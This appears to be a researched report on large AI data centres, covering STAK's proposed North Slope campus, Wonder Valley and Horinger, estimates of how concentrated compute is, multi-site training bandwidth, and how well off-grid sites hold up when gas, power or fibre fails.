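The finished weights of a model with one trillion weights fill 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint also includes the numbers the training procedure uses to adjust the weights, which brings it to about 14 terabytes. The table shows how long it would take to send these and two other loads over an otherwise unused line.

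| Load | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| Training text, 15 trillion word fragments | 60 terabytes | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| Video archive | 10,000 terabytes | 93 days | 9 days |

A hundred gigabits per second is a small part of what one pair of modern fibres can carry. Answering users in text takes even less, about 22 gigabits per second if all 460,000 chips of a 1 GW site each produced a thousand words a second. STAK is therefore right that its need for outside bandwidth is modest for its size. That need would be much larger if the campus generated video for millions of people or shared a training run with another site. Two sites that exchanged 2 terabytes every ten seconds would need 1,600 gigabits per second in each direction,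 though some training methods exchange results less often.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass, so every 100 kilometres of cable adds a millisecond of delay to a round trip. If the cable from the North Slope to Seattle were 4,500 kilometres long, it would add about 45 milliseconds. That would hardly matter except in conversations that take many exchanges, though Nathaniel Herz, a reporter who has followed the project, raised delay as a possible problem in KYUK's radio interview *Alaska's North Slope proposed as home for massive AI data center*.

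Finding a second cable route is harder. Large operators want at least two cables on separate routes, because one accident could cut two that run side by side. *After Local Zoning*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes connectivity as a greater challenge for Alaska than land or power, and cites recent failures of the state's undersea cables. Dunleavy also called fibre the main gap in Alaska's infrastructure.

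Following a pipeline can make a site's first fibre route cheaper. The pipeline company has already cleared a strip of land, obtained the rights to it and built access roads, and it needs communications to monitor the line. In the 1980s the American pipeline company Williams ran fibre through disused pipes. STAK's site is about a mile from the trans-Alaska oil pipeline and the Dalton Highway, and the telecoms company Quintillion already has fibre along that corridor to Fairbanks. Quintillion also has an undersea cable along the coast to Nome and proposes to extend it south to Homer with 933 miles of new line, which would give the North Slope a second fibre route out. STAK promises redundant fibre but has not settled the routes. Laying a cable beside the campus's own gas pipeline would save money, but one accident could cut off both the campus's fuel and its data connection.

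### What would the Alaskan campus cost?

STAK began in 2025 with plans for a cryptocurrency mine. It now plans a 715-acre campus 26 miles south of the oil town of Deadhorse. STAK Energy's *Application for Lease*, revised in March 2026, describes a power plant of about 1 GW, while the impact analysis a month later gives 1 to 3 GW. New pipelines would bring gas from fields 25 to 90 miles away. Alaska News' *State offers lease for what would be Alaska's first giant data center* (2026) reports that the state offered STAK a 50-year lease in November.

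The $500 million most often given as the project's cost covers only studying and preparing the site, engineering, the gravel road and pad, and an initial camp, according to STAK's application. It includes no turbines, computer buildings or chips, although Broadband Breakfast's *Stack Energy Proposes to Invest $500 Million to Build Massive Data Center* (2026) presents it as the price of the whole data centre. Huang has put the full cost of a 1 GW AI data centre at $50 to $60 billion, so $500 million is about 1 percent of what the first gigawatt would cost.

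STAK's founder, Sparrow Mahoney, told a conference in May that the first phase of the power infrastructure alone would need about $20 billion, according to Alaska News, a small local site. Even if that paid for all 3 GW, it would come to $6,700 per kilowatt, compared with roughly $2,000 to $2,500 for a new gas plant elsewhere in the United States. Mahoney may have included pipelines and gas treatment, but if her figure is right, the extra $4,200 per kilowatt would add about $42 per MWh, at an 8 percent return and 90 percent use. Free gas would not make up for that, because fuel for such a plant costs about $36 per MWh when gas is $4.00 per million Btu.

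An owner of AI chips could afford the extra $4.2 billion per gigawatt if Alaska offered power sooner than other places, but so far it does not. In its application, STAK planned to start operations in late 2028, but it now aims for first power in 2030 and expansion through 2032. The company also has to obtain turbines, and *A huge data center could rise on Alaska's North Slope* (Herz, 2026) reports waits of up to seven years for them.

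### Building on frozen ground

At first, while surveyors and appraisers work, STAK would pay $10 an acre a year for the land, or about $7,150 a year for the whole lease. Data centre land in northern Virginia has sold for millions of dollars an acre. But the $500 million of preparation comes to about $700,000 an acre, far more than flat farmland costs in most of the United States.

Much of the work is needed because the ground is permafrost, soil that stays frozen all year and sinks if it thaws. Builders on the North Slope therefore lay thick gravel to insulate it and stand heavy equipment on piles with cold air underneath. STAK would need about 7.1 million cubic yards of gravel, compared with 4.2 million for Willow, a large oil project in the same region. Trucks can cross the tundra only from about December to April, and STAK says it must finish the whole pad before it installs all the equipment,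 which makes it harder to start small.

Frozen ground is also an awkward site for a data centre because the facility gives off so much heat. STAK estimates that its computers would release 0.7 to 2.0 GW of heat near ground level. That looks low, because the campus would use 1 to 3 GW of electricity and nearly all of that electricity would turn into heat on the site. The company plans to use thermosyphons, sealed pipes that draw heat out of the soil in winter, but has not yet modelled how the permafrost would respond.

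The project would also need up to 1,500 construction workers, and later 50 to 150 people on rotating shifts to run it. Oil companies staff the North Slope this way, so it is feasible. But data centre electricians and network engineers are in demand everywhere, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists the supply of skilled workers among Alaska's unresolved problems.

The nearest permanent community, Nuiqsut, is about 60 miles away by air, but the site lies within areas where people traditionally hunt for food. The state received 1,205 public comments. It concluded that STAK could manage the harm to hunting and caribou, but acknowledged that the planned measures would not eliminate it.

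### Power prices and the missing gas line

Alaska's electricity is among the most expensive in the United States, according to Asmus and colleagues. This is a serious obstacle for data centres that want to buy power from the Railbelt, the grid that serves Anchorage and Fairbanks. Dunleavy hopes that a planned pipeline from the North Slope will lower the price of industrial power to five cents per kilowatt-hour, or $50 per MWh, which is still more than the $40 in the cooling example.

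STAK would avoid those prices by generating its own electricity. Unlike Project Jupiter, it could not use the grid as a backup, because its campus would have no grid connection and peak demand across the whole Railbelt was only 765 MW in 2021.

The project therefore depends on its gas supply. The region has plenty of gas. Prudhoe Bay alone holds up to 26 trillion cubic feet, and burning 500 million cubic feet a day for 15 years would use about a tenth of that. In May, a former state petroleum analyst told Herz that STAK had no gas supply. In November, STAK announced a 15-year agreement with ExxonMobil, though Alaska News' *STAK says ExxonMobil signed 15-year gas deal* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the price, volume, source or starting date. The volume matters because STAK expects to burn 350 to 500 million cubic feet a day at full capacity. At the efficiencies it gives for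 its turbines, though, generating 3 GW continuously would take 560 to 680 million.

The pipeline from the gas field does not exist, and STAK must apply for its route separately. The lines in New Mexico and Mississippi cost between $3.4 million and $10 million a mile. At those prices, a pipeline of 25 to 90 miles would cost $85 million to $900 million, and building in the Arctic will probably cost more. STAK has not named a customer or explained how it will pay for the project.

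Alaska has also elected a governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who campaigned for a moratorium on new data centres until the state had regulated them. *Alaska could become more unwelcoming of data centers* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the head of a conservation group as saying that Kreiss-Tomkins could not automatically reverse approvals already granted. But once in office he could tighten the review of remaining permits, and the gas pipeline still needs state approval.

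## How much AI computing is concentrated at a few sites, and how much of it is remote?

Five sites in the United States probably hold about an eighth of the world's AI compute, and all five are close to a city. The largest announced campuses are more remote, but they are still mostly plans.

### Counting chips from the air

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps the most detailed public database of AI data centres. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computers could draw a total of 15.7 GW, a measure Epoch calls *IT power*. With cooling and electrical losses included, the sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. They typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because some chips are always idle or under maintenance.

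Operators rarely publish such figures, so Epoch estimates them. Its researchers find a site through news reports or company announcements, then buy satellite images of it and look for permits. An air permit, for example, lists the generators and their size. The main clue to a site's power is the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, whose capacity to remove heat limits how much the computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

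IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

If the owner discloses its chips, Epoch can use a more reliable method:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 multiplier accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For example, SpaceX disclosed that the first cluster at Colossus 2, its AI division's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 110,000 Nvidia processors drawing about 210 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW. Each processor does about 2.5 times as much work as an Nvidia H100, an older chip that Epoch uses as its unit of compute, so the cluster was equivalent to about 275,000 H100s.

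Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the capacity of Colossus 2, now estimated at 1,246 MW, could easily be 900 MW or 1,700 MW. The ranking of the largest sites is also uncertain. In early November, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

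Some buildings are also hard to assess from satellite images. Epoch once mistook the dry coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

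The bigger problem is that the database is incomplete. Epoch estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Small sites and sites in countries that publish few permits are easy to overlook.

### How concentrated is it?

The five largest sites by IT power are Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Oracle's Stargate campus at Abilene in Texas, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater near Atlanta. Together they have 4.4 GW, or 28 percent of the power in Epoch's database. If they have about as much compute per megawatt as the other sites, their share of the world's AI compute is

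0.28 × 0.46 = 13 percent.

Uncertainty about the database's coverage alone widens the estimate to between 8 and 22 percent. The real share is probably slightly above the middle estimate, because the largest sites have newer chips than most sites.

Each of the five sites has a different owner, but two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, rely on four of them. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor. OpenAI uses Abilene and, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites, shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft. Losing one of these four sites would therefore affect the two developers much more than a 13 percent share of world compute suggests.

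These figures will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months. Compute has grown faster because chips have improved. The two rates imply that compute per watt at the record sites doubles about every 23 months.

Shares by country are less certain. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses another Epoch database, puts the United States at 77.6 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China at 10.8 percent. The data end in 2025 and include only the 482 clusters whose location and performance researchers could confirm. Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, so the real gap is probably smaller, though still very large.

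### Where the largest sites are

The table compares ten sites. Power is IT power in megawatts, except at Wonder Valley, where it is the developer's headline figure. "Under" gives the upper limit for a site outside Epoch's top five. Distances are approximate and are measured from the city centre.

| Site | Working | Planned | Energy source | Distance from a city | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
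| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,531 | On-site gas and batteries | In Memphis | Running and expanding |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | Grid | 20 km from South Bend | Running and expanding |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Under 1,531 | Grid and on-site gas | 10 km from Abilene | Running |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | Under 1,531 | Grid and on-site gas | 25 km from Columbus | Running |
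| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Under 1,531 | Grid | 35 km from Atlanta | Running |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Under 636 | 2,263 | Grid | 40 km from Milwaukee | Under construction |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Under 636 | 1,632 | Grid, with new gas plants | 140 km from Jackson, Mississippi | Under construction |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | On-site gas | 20 km from El Paso | Under construction, no air permit |
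| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 351 | Grid | 40 km from Hohhot | Running and expanding |
| Wonder Valley, Alberta | 0 | 7,500 | On-site gas | 40 km from Grande Prairie | Announced |

How much of this is remote depends on what counts as a large city. The five largest working sites all meet the IEA's test of being within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, so none of their power is remote by that measure. If the city must instead have a metropolitan population of at least a million, New Carlisle and Abilene count as remote, and they have 42 percent of the five sites' power. Abilene, about 240 km from Fort Worth, comes closest to what developers of remote sites have in mind. But unlike Wonder Valley and the North Slope, it has a grid connection and is next to a city of well over 100,000 people.

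On-site power does not require a remote site either. Colossus 2, which depends on gas more than any other large working site, is inside a city. It has about 1.3 GW of its own generation, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Its owner put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster. The first cluster was running eight months after crews began clearing land, partly because the site already had a large building.

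### Announced gigawatts

Epoch counts a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion, but companies can announce projects that meet neither condition. O'Leary Digital's Wonder Valley would have 7.5 GW. The company gave the same figure for its Utah campus, before O'Leary promised to halve that project's land. SpaceX has confirmed plans for up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. Together, these three proposals would have up to 21 GW, more than the total capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch's database.

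One reason developers announce so much so early is that they need a tenant to get funding. Heer (2026), in *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought*, quotes an article in The Verge in which O'Leary Digital's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem". Lenders want a tenant before they pay for a data centre, while tenants want a site with land, power and permits. A developer without a tenant therefore announces the largest campus the land could hold and hopes to attract one. The Verge calls these announced campuses "paper data centers".

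### Wonder Valley

O'Leary announced Wonder Valley in December 2024 as a C$70 billion campus in north-western Alberta. Its 7.5 GW would equal about two-thirds of what the province's grid uses in the middle of a typical day. Work was supposed to start by 2026, with the first phase running by 2027.

*The truth about Wonder Valley, Kevin O'Leary's data-centre dream* (Reevely, 2025) describes the site's advantages. It lies on the Montney Formation, one of North America's largest gas reservoirs. Some local wells yield too little gas, or gas too impure, to be worth connecting to a distant pipeline, but a nearby buyer could make them profitable. The municipal district of Greenview had also spent more than C$70 million preparing the land for heavy industry. The site has a highway, a railway, a power line and a river nearby, and the company also cites the cold climate. Three earlier projects to turn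 gas into fuels or chemicals failed despite having the same gas, road and river.

Poor wells could supply only a small part of the campus. MacPherson (2025), in *O'Leary's Gas-Powered Data Centre Emissions Could Wipe Out Alberta's Coal Phaseout Gains*, reports that the full project would need about 10 percent of Alberta's gas supply. At the heat rate used for Project Jupiter, generating 7.5 GW would burn about 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Wonder Valley would have to compete for much of that gas with the export terminals on Canada's west coast, which draw on the same formation. Jason Wang of the Pembina Institute, an environmental research group, estimated for the same article that the campus would emit 25.7 to 30.5 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, about the same as the 27 million tonnes a year Alberta saved by giving up coal power.

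The budget of C$70 billion, roughly US$50 billion, is also too small for a 7.5 GW campus. Epoch puts the cost of an AI data centre at about US$30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including chips, so 7.5 GW would cost about US$225 billion. The budget must therefore leave out most of the chips or most of the campus. The planned size is also unclear, since MacPherson (2026), in *O'Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews*, gives it as 9 GW. The two figures would agree if the computers used 7.5 GW and cooling and losses added 20 percent, but the company may have changed its plans.

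By December 2025 the district's head of industrial development hoped that construction of Wonder Valley might start in late 2028. In June 2026 the company hoped to start in 2027, according to Boekhoff in *Kevin O'Leary's Huge Data Center in Canada Faces a Skeptical Public*. Palandjian says that big technology companies won't talk to a developer who can't show how the first data centres could be running by mid-2028. Even a 2027 start would probably miss that date, since the fastest large sites still take more than a few months to build and Wonder Valley also needs a power station. Microsoft's president in Canada told Reevely that his company was not part of the discussions.

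The project also faces a legal dispute with the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a First Nation of about 4,000 members who trap in the area and rely on the Smoky River for water. The Nation opposed the province's sale of the land to Greenview in 2022. In January 2025 a provincial spokesman said any water licence would depend on proper consultation with First Nations. In April the Nation's representatives met Alberta ministers and learned that the province had issued the licence the day before. Officials told them the licence would not affect their treaty rights and that the province therefore had no duty to consult them.

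The officials are right that a licence does not itself take water out of the river. But it sets how much the project may take, so a consultation held afterwards would start with one of the main questions already decided.

The amount of water needed depends mostly on the cooling system. Greenview wanted to take 24 million cubic metres a year from the river, but O'Leary Digital now expects to need less than 6 million. Wang estimated 112 to 195 million for the completed campus and its power plant. Evaporating roughly 13 million cubic metres a year removes 1 GW of heat, so removing the computers' 7.5 GW this way would take nearly 100 million. Wang's range is therefore reasonable for a campus that relies on evaporation. With 6 million cubic metres, evaporation could remove only about 6 percent of the computers' heat, and dry coolers would have to handle almost all the rest. That is feasible in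 northern Alberta, but Palandjian said only that the company was looking at technologies that use less water.

Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation went to court over the licence in 2025. O'Leary's company tried to block the case, but the court refused in August 2026 (Appel, 2026, *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court*), and the company appealed (Walker, 2026, *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front to Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's water*). Meanwhile, Alberta had exempted the project from an environmental impact assessment, citing the existing water and power systems (CBC News, 2026, *AI data centre proposed by Kevin O'Leary exempt from Alberta environmental impact*), although the campus would need several gigawatts of new generation. The Nation challenged the exemption in September. In October it filed a third case because the province had chosen its lowest level of consultation and given the Nation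 15 working days to respond to the plans (Weisberg, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*).

The province still supports Wonder Valley. In August the Government of Alberta announced that the site would become a Designated Industrial Zone, which is meant to simplify approvals (*Greenlighting growth in Greenview*, 2026). But the project has no announced tenant and no environmental or power plant approvals. The land sale has not closed, according to Baxtel's *O'Leary Digital*. O'Leary Digital announced in February that permitting was under way in Alberta, but in October Greenview's planning department said that nobody had filed a permit application. The court is due to hear the water case this month.

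Meta has moved much faster in the same province. In June 2026 Alberta approved Meta's C$13 billion data centre in Sturgeon County, about 40 km from Edmonton (Lennox (2026), in *AI Data Centres Invade Alberta*), and the company broke ground in July. Meta will use the site itself, so it did not have to find a tenant first.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a region with plenty of coal and wind power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its computing capacity. They found four buildings with dense cooling equipment. To tell whether the buildings were in use, they looked for vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears around the fans, which show that the blades are turning. Three were running. From Huawei's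 chip sales, they estimated that these buildings held about 113,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s.

Horinger had about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2 at the time. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent. The estimate for Horinger has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the figure could be from about 2 to 10 percent. In August 2024, the largest site in the world was a Google site about the size of Horinger.

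Colossus 2 has 18 times as much compute as Horinger because it has 7.3 times as much IT power and gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, thanks to Nvidia's more efficient chips. Most of the gap therefore comes from the size of the site, which might suggest that Horinger just needs more electricity.

The evidence points to a shortage of chips instead. Cottier and Bye found that the four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their expected power use at only 216 MW when all four are running. The lower figure is based on about a quarter of the racks being empty, the reported rate for the area. Weak demand could also leave racks empty, but Huawei's chip output is known to be small. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls make hard to buy. In its study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will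 have 11 times as much of this memory and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia, however much power Inner Mongolia could supply.

Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. Horinger's main chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the site holds only about 11 percent of those Huawei had sold by March 2026. The rest are spread over many places, so a Chinese company that wanted to train a very large model would have a strong reason to link several sites.

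### One training run at several sites

The usual way to link sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. In every step, each site works out how the weights should change. The sites then exchange their results, average them and make the same changes to every copy. If a site has to wait for each exchange to finish, the share of time it spends computing is

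*k* × *t* ÷ (*k* × *t* + *D* ÷ *B*)

where *k* is the number of steps between exchanges, *t* is the time one step takes, *D* is the amount of data each site sends and *B* is the capacity of the line. For a model with one trillion weights, *D* is about 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. The table assumes that a step takes ten seconds.

| Steps between exchanges | At 100 gigabits per second | At 1,600 gigabits per second |
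|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 50% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 500 | 97% | Over 99% |

A site can also send one set of results while it computes the next, which avoids much of the waiting. Distance hardly matters, since even 1,100 km of cable adds only 11 milliseconds to a round trip. One pair of modern fibres could carry the 1,600 gigabits per second, so the line would cost little compared with the data centres at either end.

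Exchanging results less often saves bandwidth, but the copies drift apart between exchanges and the model may learn less from the same data. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that exchanged results 500 times less often with no loss of quality. They tested it on models with at most 400 million weights, so the result may not hold for trillion-weight models, which are thousands of times larger.

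Companies with good networks do not need such methods. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model at several data centres in 2023 and exchanged results at every step. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was linking its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, about 1,100 km apart, so they could work on the same training run. China has opened a network that connects 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a hardware installer's blog. The table shows that 98 percent is possible, but the figure means little without knowing how large the model was and how often the sites exchanged results.

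Linking sites makes a training run less dependent on any one of them if they are similar in size. If one of two equal sites burned down, the run could resume at the other from the last checkpoint, and the remaining work would take twice as long. It would take five times as long if the lost site had 80 percent of the compute.

Linking sites can also make interruptions more common. If each of five sites is available 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all five are available at once only about 95 percent of the time. A run that needs every site would therefore stop more often than a run at one site. Operators can avoid this by letting the other sites continue when one fails.

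## Can a remote site keep running when its gas, power or fibre fails?

A site with its own gas plant can easily keep running if a turbine breaks. But if it loses its only pipeline, nearly all its chips will stop within hours unless the owner has stored a lot of fuel or has another source of power. If the fibre fails, the chips keep running but users can't reach them.

### Two ways to power the chips

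If the public grid fails, a site connected to it switches to batteries and then to diesel generators. Many operators keep enough fuel to run the generators for a day or two.

A site with no grid link depends on a longer chain of equipment, in which the gas wells, the processing plant, the pipeline and enough turbines must all work at once.

| | Grid with diesel back-up | Own gas plant, no grid link |
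|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | Grid, transmission line, transformers | Wells, processing plant, pipeline, turbines |
| First minutes of a failure | Batteries | Batteries and spare turbines |
| Longer failure | Diesel generators | Spare turbines, if gas still arrives |
| What can stop all the site's generators | No diesel, or a fault in shared switchgear | No gas, or a fault in shared switchgear or controls |
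| Restart | From the grid | From a small generator on the site |

Both designs also need working cooling, and both need fibre for any work that serves people elsewhere.

When one power station on the grid fails, hundreds of others make up the difference. On an isolated 1 GW site, losing a 50 MW turbine removes 5 percent of the supply, and the remaining turbines slow down unless batteries or spare capacity fill the gap within seconds. If the turbines slow down too much, protective switches disconnect them to prevent damage, and the whole site loses power.

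### Spare turbines and the single pipeline

Engineers call the number of machines a site needs *N*, so a site with one spare has N+1. Suppose a 1 GW site needs twenty 50 MW turbines, and each works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All twenty will work at once only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). With one spare, the site has enough working turbines 72 percent of the time, with two 91 percent, and with four 99.4 percent. If the site is one turbine short, the operator can keep it running by pausing a twentieth of the chips.

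Spares do nothing for the gas supply:

time at full power = time the gas arrives × time enough turbines work

If the gas arrives 99.5 percent of the time, a site with four spare generators has full power 98.9 percent of the time. Forty spares would raise that to 99.5 percent, which still leaves the site without full power for 44 hours a year.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting AI infrastructure from the American Security Project, describes a stronger standard called 2N, in which the owner duplicates the power, the cooling and the AI hardware. But two complete power stations on one pipeline would both stop if the pipeline failed. Turbines can also fail together if they share a design fault or if ice blocks their air intakes, so the calculation above is optimistic.

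The gas already in the pipeline is a small reserve. If the supply stops at the far end, a 50-mile pipeline half a metre in diameter might hold enough usable gas to generate 1 GW of power for about two hours.

### Two winter storms

The worst recent American gas supply failure came in February 2021, when an Arctic front reached Texas. Gas comes out of a well with water, which can freeze and block the equipment. Icy roads also kept crews from emptying the tanks that collect the water, and a well shuts down when its tank is full. At the lowest point, Texas produced 70 percent less gas than its January average, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the grid, and FERC approves them.

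Freezing weather caused 58 percent of the fall in gas production across the region, and power cuts at gas facilities caused another fifth to a quarter. Utilities had no record that many of these facilities were critical, so they cut power to them while trying to save the grid. This reduced the gas supply to power stations and made the electricity shortage worse. But 60 percent of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems ran into them before grid operators began cutting off customers, so the power cuts did not start the problem.

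In the early hours of February 15, the Texas grid operators had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They prevented this by cutting off power to customers. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died.

FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) gives figures for comparison from that storm, which was milder but covered most of the eastern United States.

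| | February 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in gas production, lower 48 states | 28% | 16% |
| Generating units that failed or lost output | 1,045 | 1,702 |
| Largest unplanned loss at one time | 65,622 MW | 90,500 MW |
| Failures due to freezing | 44% | 31% |
| Failures due to fuel problems | 31% | 24% |
| Failures due to mechanical or electrical faults | 21% | 41% |
| Customer demand cut off | 23,418 MW | Over 5,400 MW |

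In New York, pressure fell on every interstate pipeline that supplies the utility Con Edison. The utility kept its local network running partly with gas from its own liquefied natural gas plant. If the network had failed, workers would have had to relight every customer's pilot light by hand, which Con Edison expected to take months.

Gas supply can also fail in regions with cold winters. In 2022, production fell by 23 to 54 percent in the Marcellus and Utica gas fields, which lie mainly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia. Power stations in cold regions may be better prepared than those in Texas, since many in Texas stand in the open while those in North Dakota are often inside buildings. But in both storms, at least three-quarters of the freezing failures at power stations happened at temperatures the units were supposed to withstand, so a plant's design temperature is weak evidence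 that it will run.

Firm contracts for gas and its transport might help, although they cannot restore production from frozen wells. Many gas plants buy fuel or pipeline space that the supplier may withhold when supplies are tight. Only 29 percent of the units with fuel problems in 2021 had firm contracts for both, but we would need the same figure for the plants that kept running to know how much protection these contracts give.

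### What has changed since

Since 2023, federal rules have required power station owners to prepare cold-weather plans, protect equipment from freezing and inspect that protection every year. Texas law also requires important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather and register as critical, so that utilities know not to cut their power.

Gas production fell only moderately during the storms of early 2026, and neither the gas system nor the grid suffered a significant disruption, FERC and NERC reported in September. *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), a review by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, records no systemwide outages in the January storm. But NERC's president, Jim Robb, said the storms had brought the system "close to the edge". For several days in late January, every gas-fired plant in New England relied on deliveries of liquefied gas, according to Power Magazine.

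Grid Strategies' *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* estimates that gas plants in three large grid regions produced only 69 percent of their expected output when demand peaked, a shortfall of 52,000 MW. Some of that capacity may have been held in reserve, and the consultancy is arguing for more transmission lines, but the shortfall is large enough to take seriously. NERC again warns of pipeline constraints this winter in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

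The new rules cover equipment needed to run an interconnected grid, so they probably don't apply to a private power station serving an off-grid data centre. The station's owner can follow them voluntarily, and has a strong financial reason to do so.

### How much fuel would a site have to store?

Suppose the gas stops and a 1 GW site has to run for a day on diesel, with a heat rate of 9.5 million Btu per MWh. It needs

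24,000 MWh × 9.5 million = 228 billion Btu.

A US gallon of diesel contains about 137,400 Btu, so this comes to

228 billion ÷ 137,400 = 1.66 million gallons.

One tank 25 metres across and 13 metres high could hold a day's worth of diesel for the site, but refilling it would take about 180 road tankers. At $4 a gallon, the fuel would cost $6.6 million. Leaving the site idle for the day would cost about $14 million, based on the figures for Project Jupiter, so diesel is worth burning if the owner already has the tank and turbines that can run on either gas or diesel.

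STAK Energy's plans for Alaska's North Slope include nothing on this scale. Its lease application promises diesel generators for "maintenance or gas supply interruptions" and rules out long-term bulk storage of gas, but it lists only about nine diesel tanks of 500 gallons each. That fuel could supply 1 GW for four minutes or 1 MW for nearly three days, so it would be useful for heating the camp, running the controls and restarting the turbines. The design is unfinished, but as it stands the chips would shut down soon after the gas supply failed.

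The main alternatives compare as follows for a 1 GW site. The battery price is the $200 per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, and the pipeline price is based on the range of costs in New Mexico and Mississippi.

| Source | What the site would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | $4.8 billion for one day | Too expensive beyond a few hours |
| Diesel | 1.7 million gallons a day | Hard to refill by road in a storm |
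| Liquefied gas | 2.7 million gallons a day | Needs a very cold tank and a way to fill it |
| Second pipeline | $170–500 million for 50 miles | Empty if the same wells freeze |
| Grid link | 1,000 MW of reliable supply | Years of waiting, and the grid may fail in the same storm |

Batteries are best for the first minutes after a turbine fails or the chips' demand jumps. Utility Dive reported that several grid organisations said batteries also helped them through the cold of January 2025. For an outage of several days, liquefied gas is probably the best way to store energy at a gas-fired site, because ordinary gas turbines can burn it once it has warmed back into a gas. Ten days' supply would fit in one tank of the size used at import terminals. The owner could fill the tank slowly from the pipeline in summer, but would need a liquefaction plant.

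A second pipeline protects against a broken pipe or a failed compressor. To protect against a freeze as well, its gas has to come from a different field, or at least from different wells and a different processing plant. A small grid link can also help. At a 1 GW campus, 50 MW would be enough only to keep the controls and some important computers running and help restart the turbines.

### When the fibre breaks

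Sea ice has twice cut Quintillion's undersea cable off Alaska's Arctic coast. In June 2023 a moving ridge of ice scraped the seabed and cut it about 34 miles offshore, in 90 feet of water (Alaska Public Media's *Cut cable causes weeks-long North Slope, Northwest Alaska internet and cellphone outages* (2023)). The repair took three months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Quintillion to Repair Broken Arctic Fiber Line After Six-Month Delay*.

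Ice cut the cable again in almost the same area in January 2025, and repair ships could not get through until August. Quintillion had expected the repair itself to take about a week (*Outage Update*), so ice caused nearly all the delay. Quintillion fixed the cable around the start of September and finished restoring service in October, almost nine months after the break (Casper (2025)). In milder waters, the telecoms company GCI restored service within about three weeks of damage to a cable serving western Alaska and the Aleutian Islands (Ellis (2026), in *06-17-26 KUAC MORNING NEWS*).

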